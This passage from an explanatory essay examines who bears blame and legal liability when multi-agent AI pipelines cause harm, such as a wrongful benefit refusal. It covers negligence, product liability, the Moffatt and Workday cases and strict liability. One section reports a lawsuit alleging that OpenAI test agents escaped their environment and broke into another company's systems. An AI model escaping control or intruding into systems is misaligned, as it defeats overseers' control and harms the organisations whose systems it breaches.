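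By contrast, in an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI. Participants seemed to divide responsibility among the humans and judge the AI separately. They judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored safety tests for profit or never run them.

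Whether people blame machines more or less than humans depends on the comparison. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews two experiments on shared and automated driving. In one, participants blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, but in the other they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. It also describes research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

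People also tend to credit good outcomes to a larger group than they blame for bad ones, according to evidence cited in *Who is responsible?* (2025). Research cited in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that operators tend to take personal blame for a team's failures but share the credit for its successes. The caseworker's readiness to accept that the refusal was her fault would therefore be weak evidence that it was.

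### Who answers for the wrongful refusal

Blame depends on what each party could know and prevent, but a party may also have to help repair the damage. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, compensating the victim, sanctioning whoever was responsible, and preventing a repeat. No single party can do all of this for the claimant.

| Party | What it could know | What it could prevent | What it can repair |
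|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That the model sometimes misreads documents, but not this agency's rules | Little, beyond improving the model and publishing its weaknesses | The general weakness, if there is one |
| Pipeline developer | That the payslip stopped at the evidence agent, and, with a few test claims, that back pay caused errors | The error itself, by adding a check, and its spread, by passing on the payslip | The handoff and the approval screen |
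| Agency managers (operator) | How long each review took, and how many planted errors caseworkers caught | Rushed approvals, by adding staff or delaying the launch | The stopped payment, her losses, and other claims with the same error |
| Agency leadership (principal) | That the deadline would put pressure on reviews, and that a wrong refusal could cost a home | The conflict between speed and care, by ranking the goals | The agenda, with a public explanation |
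| Caseworker | That the income was above the limit, and that she had too little time | This refusal, if she had opened the file, and perhaps later ones, by reporting her workload | The claimant's record, with an honest account of what she saw |
| Claimant | Her own income, but not how the agency had calculated it | Nothing before the letter arrived | She owes no repair |

On these facts, the pipeline's developer and the agency's managers deserve most of the blame. Back pay is common enough that a competent test should have included it, and anyone who timed the approvals would have seen that nobody was reading the files. How much blame each deserves depends on what they told each other. The managers are more to blame if they launched after the developer warned them that it had not tested back pay, and the developer is more to blame if it claimed to have tested it.

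The leadership is at fault if it knew reviews were suffering and kept the deadline. If the managers hid the problem, the leadership has an excuse but still owes the claimant an answer. The model's developer may bear very little responsibility, because if the evidence agent's instructions never mentioned back pay, the model may have followed them exactly. The employer bears no responsibility, since paying wages late doesn't give it a duty to guard against errors in a benefits office's software.

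Perhaps the caseworker should apologise to the claimant, but the agency should not let hers be the only apology. Someone with authority over the pipeline should tell the claimant what went wrong, restore her payments from the date they stopped and check whether other people with back pay received the same letter.

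## Legal liability of developers, operators and supervisors

Restoring the claimant's payments would not cover everything she lost. Suppose her landlord evicted her before the agency corrected its mistake, and moving, a new deposit and higher rent cost her €9,000. An appeal normally settles only whether she gets the benefit, so she needs a separate legal claim to recover that money. She can't sue an AI agent, because it has no legal personality and no assets.

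Suppose also that the agency bought the evidence agent from one supplier and the assessment agent from another, and that the pipeline's developer connected them. The claimant could consider four kinds of claim. The details vary between countries, but the outline is similar across much of Europe and North America:

| Claim | What she must prove | Who pays | The difficulty in her case |
|---|---|---|---|
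| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss that resulted | The careless party | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defective product, damage of a kind the law covers, and a causal link | Usually the manufacturer, even if it was careful | The law mostly covers injury and damaged property |
| Employer's liability for staff | An employee's wrongful act in the course of the job | The employer | The caseworker may have done nothing wrongful |
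| Contract | A contract, a breach and a resulting loss | The party that broke the contract | She has no contract with the agency or its suppliers |

### Negligence

American courts often decide what counts as reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to AI. A party is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

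where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

If 10% of the pipeline's proposed refusals are wrong and each wrong one costs a household €2,000 on average, the expected loss is €200 per proposed refusal. Having a caseworker read the payslip for seven and a half minutes costs about €5 in wages. Even if she catches only half of the wrong refusals, this check prevents €100 of expected loss per proposed refusal, so the agency would look negligent if it skipped it.

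Htin argues that the formula breaks down for many AI systems because nobody can say what *B* is. If a hospital uses AI to find tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor can't verify each finding. A court might then excuse everyone, or infer from the accident that somebody must have been careless. This problem is much smaller for the benefits agency, because its staff can read a payslip.

Htin wants courts to define reasonable care more concretely. Operators would have to train reviewers on the system's typical failures and design the review around what people can actually do, for example by having a judge write down reasons before seeing a risk score. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both operators and developers would have to monitor the system and report failures after launch. Under this proposal, a company that knew of a flaw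 and didn't fix it would be negligent, much like a car maker that fails to issue a recall.

When several suppliers are involved, the claimant does not have to identify the single decisive step that failure-tracing software is designed to find, because more than one careless party can be a legal cause of the same loss. She could argue that the evidence agent's supplier should have tested back pay, that the pipeline's developer should have passed on the payslip, and that the agency should have given its caseworkers more time. The assessment agent's supplier has a better defence, because its agent applied the rule correctly to the figure it received.

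Medsker and Virmani think agentic AI undermines this way of finding fault, which assumes human actors, sequential decisions and traceable causes. That overstates the problem in a case like this one, where a good log would show how the wrong figure passed between systems. Cost is a more ordinary obstacle, since expert analysis of three companies' systems could easily cost more than the €9,000 she hopes to recover.

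A claimant's biggest problem may be that the loss is purely financial. Courts in England, Canada and much of the United States generally don't compensate such loss when carelessness caused it, unless an exception applies, and public bodies often have further protection from liability.

#### Moffatt v. Air Canada

One exception is negligent misrepresentation, where someone relies on careless information from a party that owed them a duty of care. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about flights in November 2022. The chatbot suggested customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Moffatt booked a flight and later learned from the airline's staff that this was not allowed.

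The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on its contract terms, but Foster & Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* explains that this defence failed because the airline never produced the relevant terms.

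Air Canada said it would comply with the decision, which does not bind other courts. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, because it concerned the company's duty to give accurate information.

The case helps the benefits claimant only a little. She lost her home because the agency stopped paying, not because she relied on something it told her. The case would be a closer parallel if the letter had wrongly said that she couldn't appeal and she had missed the deadline as a result.

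### Product liability

A claimant in a product liability case has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In the United States, the law varies by state, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

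The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, so an agency that launched its pipeline before that date would stay under them unless a later change was substantial enough to make the pipeline a new product.

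Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date. A claimant normally can't rely directly on a directive against a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, she may have to wait for its national law.

Under the new rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. Htin highlights another presumption, for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

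Under the Directive, the pipeline's developer would also be liable as manufacturer of the whole product, and the evidence agent's supplier as manufacturer of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability, but an operator that only uses the product does not. The developer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by pointing out that a caseworker should have caught the error.

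None of this helps the housing claimant much. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If the same evidence agent misread a patient's weight and a hospital gave a dangerous dose as a result, the Directive would cover the injury. A family evicted because of the same kind of mistake would have to show something like a diagnosed depressive illness to claim under it.

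### An organisation's liability for its staff and systems

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant could therefore sue the agency if the caseworker carelessly approved the refusal.

Software is not an employee, so its mistakes don't fit this rule directly. A court would look instead at what the organisation did, such as buying an untested agent or leaving it in charge of refusals. The agency is also not usually responsible for wrongs committed by its suppliers' employees, because suppliers are independent businesses. But it still has its own duty to choose suppliers carefully, and a public authority can't get rid of a statutory duty by outsourcing the work.

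#### Mobley v. Workday

A case against Workday, an American company that sells hiring software, tests whether the supplier can also be directly liable for decisions its customers make. The claim is that Workday itself, not its software, is an "agent" in the older sense of a person or company that acts on another's behalf.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In the main ruling, from July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates, which would make it their agent under federal discrimination law (Seyfarth, *Mobley v. Workday*, 2024). Supplying a spreadsheet or email program would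 not make a vendor an agent, because employers do not delegate such decisions to those programs.

Lin gave the example of employers who use a tool without knowing that its supplier deliberately built it to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Under a narrower reading, without the agency theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability under that law would depend on its own conduct and not on whether its customers were also liable. Applicants in other states can use the law because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Workday says the claims are false. It told Reuters that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring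 decisions (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

These rulings decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The age claim went further in May 2025, when the court let other applicants join it, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this step is low. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

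On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that used a feature and nearly 500 that didn't. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

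The agency theory depends on discrimination statutes that cover an employer's agents. The benefits claimant would need a law with similar wording. They would also need evidence that the pipeline treated a protected group worse, since a misread payslip alone would not be discrimination.

The Workday plaintiffs have also had trouble getting evidence, and a claimant against several suppliers should expect the same. Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday also didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because its contracts gave it no right to demand that data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

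### When several parties owe the same money

If the claimant overcomes all these obstacles, a court might find the evidence agent's supplier 50% at fault, the pipeline's developer 30% and the agency 20%. If their liability is several, each owes only its own share: €4,500, €2,700 and €1,800. If it is joint and several, she can collect the full €9,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others.

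The difference is largest when one party has no money:

| | Everyone can pay | The evidence agent's supplier is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | She receives €9,000 | She receives €4,500 |
| Joint and several liability | She receives €9,000 | She receives €9,000 |

In the bottom right case, the other two have to cover the missing €4,500. If they divide the whole loss in proportion to their fault, the developer pays €5,400 and the agency €3,600. This can seem harsh on an agency that was only 20% at fault, but otherwise the claimant, who was not at fault, would bear that €4,500.

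Joint and several liability suits agent pipelines well because the claimant doesn't have to argue about how to divide the fault among the companies, which she is badly placed to do. She can sue the agency, which she knows and which can pay, and leave it to seek contributions from its suppliers. When several companies are liable for a defective product, the EU's revised Directive makes them jointly and severally liable. Many American states have restricted the rule. California, for example, keeps it for economic losses such as rent but not for pain and suffering.

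### How contracts and insurance shift the loss

The claimant has no contract to sue on, but the agency has one with each supplier. If the evidence agent's supplier promised 99% accuracy on payslips and delivered 95%, the agency could claim for breach of contract without proving that the supplier was careless. It would have to show what was promised, how the agent fell short and what that cost.

The same contract may limit how much the agency can recover from the supplier. Suppose the back-pay error cost 400 households €9,000 each, or €3.6 million in total. If the agency has to compensate them all and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees of €250,000, the agency has to bear the remaining €3.35 million itself. The households never agreed to the cap, so it would not limit their own claims against the supplier.

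Companies can also shift losses through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. An agency with bargaining power might get one from the pipeline's developer. A small customer on standard terms may instead have to indemnify the supplier. The pipeline's developer may have promised the agency reliable results even though the model's supplier promised the developer very little.

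Under the EU's revised Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Businesses can still divide the loss among themselves. For instance, a manufacturer can agree not to reclaim money from a very small company that supplied a defective software component.

The contract should also specify who keeps the evidence. The Workday plaintiffs had difficulties because the supplier and its customers could each say the other was responsible. An agency could require every supplier to keep versions, messages and tool calls for as long as claimants can sue, and to hand them over on request.

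Insurance moves the loss again, to an insurer that collects premiums from many organisations. Htin describes insurers as applying the Hand formula through their prices. If displaying payslips costs the agency €20,000 a year and lowers its premium by €30,000, the agency has a reason to display them even without a court order. Insurers also learn of accidents at many organisations, including some that those organisations would prefer to hide.

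Insurance works only if insurers will cover the risk and know how to price it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI. An organisation's general liability insurance might therefore not cover its agents' mistakes. Insurers also prefer risks that don't all materialise at once, but a faulty model update could cause the same error at hundreds of customers on the same day.

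### California's suit against OpenAI

Both states and victims can sue. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices,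 impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case has just begun, and the court has made no findings.

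If the state's argument succeeds, it could simplify other cases about large groups of agents. Hundreds of agents took part in the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI could have predicted each action, but the state focuses on the earlier decision to run the test. A benefits claimant could similarly argue that the agency should have foreseen wrongful refusals in general, even if nobody could have foreseen hers.

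The suit will not show how to divide liability among suppliers, since OpenAI ran both the models and the test. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for its losses, which this suit does not cover.

### The law in December 2026

Recent changes have gone in different directions, and several of the most discussed measures are not yet law or never will be:

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | What it does or would do |
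|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously |
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Adopted, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Makes software manufacturers liable without fault for certain kinds of damage |
| Operators' duties under the EU AI Act | Adopted, but postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses | Sets duties for operators, backed by fines |
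| EU's AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault easier to prove |
| SAFE AI Act in the US Congress | Discussion draft | Would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused a harm. If the benefits agency were in California, neither it nor its suppliers could defend themselves by saying that the agents acted on their own. They wouldn't be automatically liable, because they could still dispute that they caused the loss, argue that it was unforeseeable, or blame another company. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a narrower Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

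The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it appears dangerous, they must suspend it and report the problem. Operators that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Operators must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

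The Act gives the claimant no right to compensation. She would have to sue under national law and use the breach as evidence that the agency had been careless. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to make such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under some conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. Medsker and Virmani describe the directive's withdrawal and the AI Act's delay as a retreat. The revised Product Liability Directive strengthens claims for injuries, but people with financial losses still depend on national rules.

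The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It seems to apply most clearly to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The housing refusal is a harder case, because the agency wanted its action agent to send refusals.

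### When a supervisor is personally exposed

In many countries, claimants can sue the caseworker, because employees remain liable for their own negligence even when their employer is liable too. Claimants rarely have much reason to do so, since the employer has more money. Some countries give officials more protection, such as Germany, where the state generally pays for an official's breach of duty and can reclaim the money only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

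A court would ask what a reasonable caseworker would have done with the same screen and the same time. The caseworker would have a good defence if she had ten seconds and saw only the words "income above limit", but a poor one if she had opened the payslip, noticed the back pay and approved the refusal anyway.

The agency can discipline her without a court finding her negligent, although employment law often requires a fair procedure. The agency would have trouble defending a dismissal if she had followed its targets. Htin writes that people already blame social workers for ignoring the data when they override predictive software and something terrible happens, and for discrimination when they follow the software and it discriminates.

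Prosecution normally requires a much worse lapse than ordinary carelessness, and usually a much worse harm than a lost benefit. After an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, the company settled with her family. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. A driver who looks away from the road is easier to prosecute than a company whose software misclassified a pedestrian, partly because criminal courts are used to judging drivers.

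Executives can also be sued personally. The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct that harmed ChatGPT users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the state's claims. These are allegations, and they concern decisions about a whole product, which a caseworker doesn't make.

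### Whether a human reviewer changes the organisation's liability

Adding a reviewer doesn't transfer the agency's liability to her. If she reviews carelessly, the agency is normally liable for her carelessness as well as its own. But having a reviewer does affect what counts as reasonable care. An agency that gives her the payslip, enough time and the power to refuse can argue that it took a serious precaution.

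A nominal review might make the agency's legal position worse. If the agency's own tests show that caseworkers miss most planted errors and it changes nothing, the claimant can argue that the agency knew the safeguard didn't work. This may tempt managers not to test, but they would gain less than they might expect, because courts also ask what a reasonable agency would have found out. The Workday ruling suggests that managers, at least in the United States, may also be tempted to run the tests through lawyers and keep the results confidential.

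Suppliers have more to gain from a human reviewer, since they can say that a person made the decision, as Workday does about recruiters. Judge Lin's 2024 ruling shows the weakness of this argument, because a tool that recommends some candidates and rejects others may already be taking part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *SCHUFA*.

Chiodo and colleagues find that the more often a person contributes during the work, the easier it is to explain the result, but the harder it is to say who is responsible for it. If a caseworker can only stop a refusal, the system's developers clearly shaped the decision. If she answers five questions along the way, the decision combines her answers with the agents' calculations. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to distinguish between these arrangements and to avoid making the reviewer a scapegoat. Joint and several liability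 would help claimants, who could be paid before anyone works out each party's share.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. This would spare the claimant the expense of proving what each supplier should have tested. It would also affect how much companies use AI, as well as how carefully. Under negligence, an agency that takes every reasonable precaution can automate any number of refusals and leave claimants to bear the losses from the remaining errors. If the agency had to pay for those errors, it would have to consider whether automating refusals was worthwhile.

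Htin accepts that strict liability makes manufacturers take into account the cost of the harm they cause, but prefers negligence because strict liability might make developers pay for rare failures that nobody could have foreseen. That would discourage innovation and could be especially hard on open-source projects. Htin also argues that strict liability suits products that stay the same after sale better than models that keep changing, and that courts have tended to start with strict liability for new technologies and move towards negligence as the risks became familiar.

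The most serious of these concerns is about unforeseeable failures, particularly for small developers who can't get insurance. The others are weaker because a strict liability law can still require a defect, excuse misuse and exempt hobbyists. The EU's revised Directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, but covers defects that arise later from updates under the manufacturer's control. The history is also mixed. American product law moved from negligence to strict liability in the 1960s, then partly moved back for design defects.

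Htin proposes a compromise. When AI causes a harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Texas already offers some protection of this kind. Claimants would no longer have to explain how a model works internally, and careful developers would know what to do. But a developer could complete every step of a general framework and still fail to send the payslip to the assessment agent. Following the standard should therefore count as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof.

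There is a good argument for making the agency strictly liable for wrongful benefit refusals. It chose the pipeline, saves money by using it and can negotiate with the suppliers, while the claimant can do none of these things. The law also makes errors fairly clear, because the claimant was either entitled to the benefit or not. Public funds would bear the cost, and an agency worried about liability might go back to slow manual decisions that leave people waiting for money. It could limit these delays by automating awards and leaving refusals to caseworkers.

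Strict liability fits less well where there is no agreed right answer. If one caseworker would reduce a family's repayments and another would pause them, a court can't compare the pipeline's output with a correct one. It would have to ask whether the agency decided reasonably, which is much of the enquiry that strict liability was supposed to avoid.
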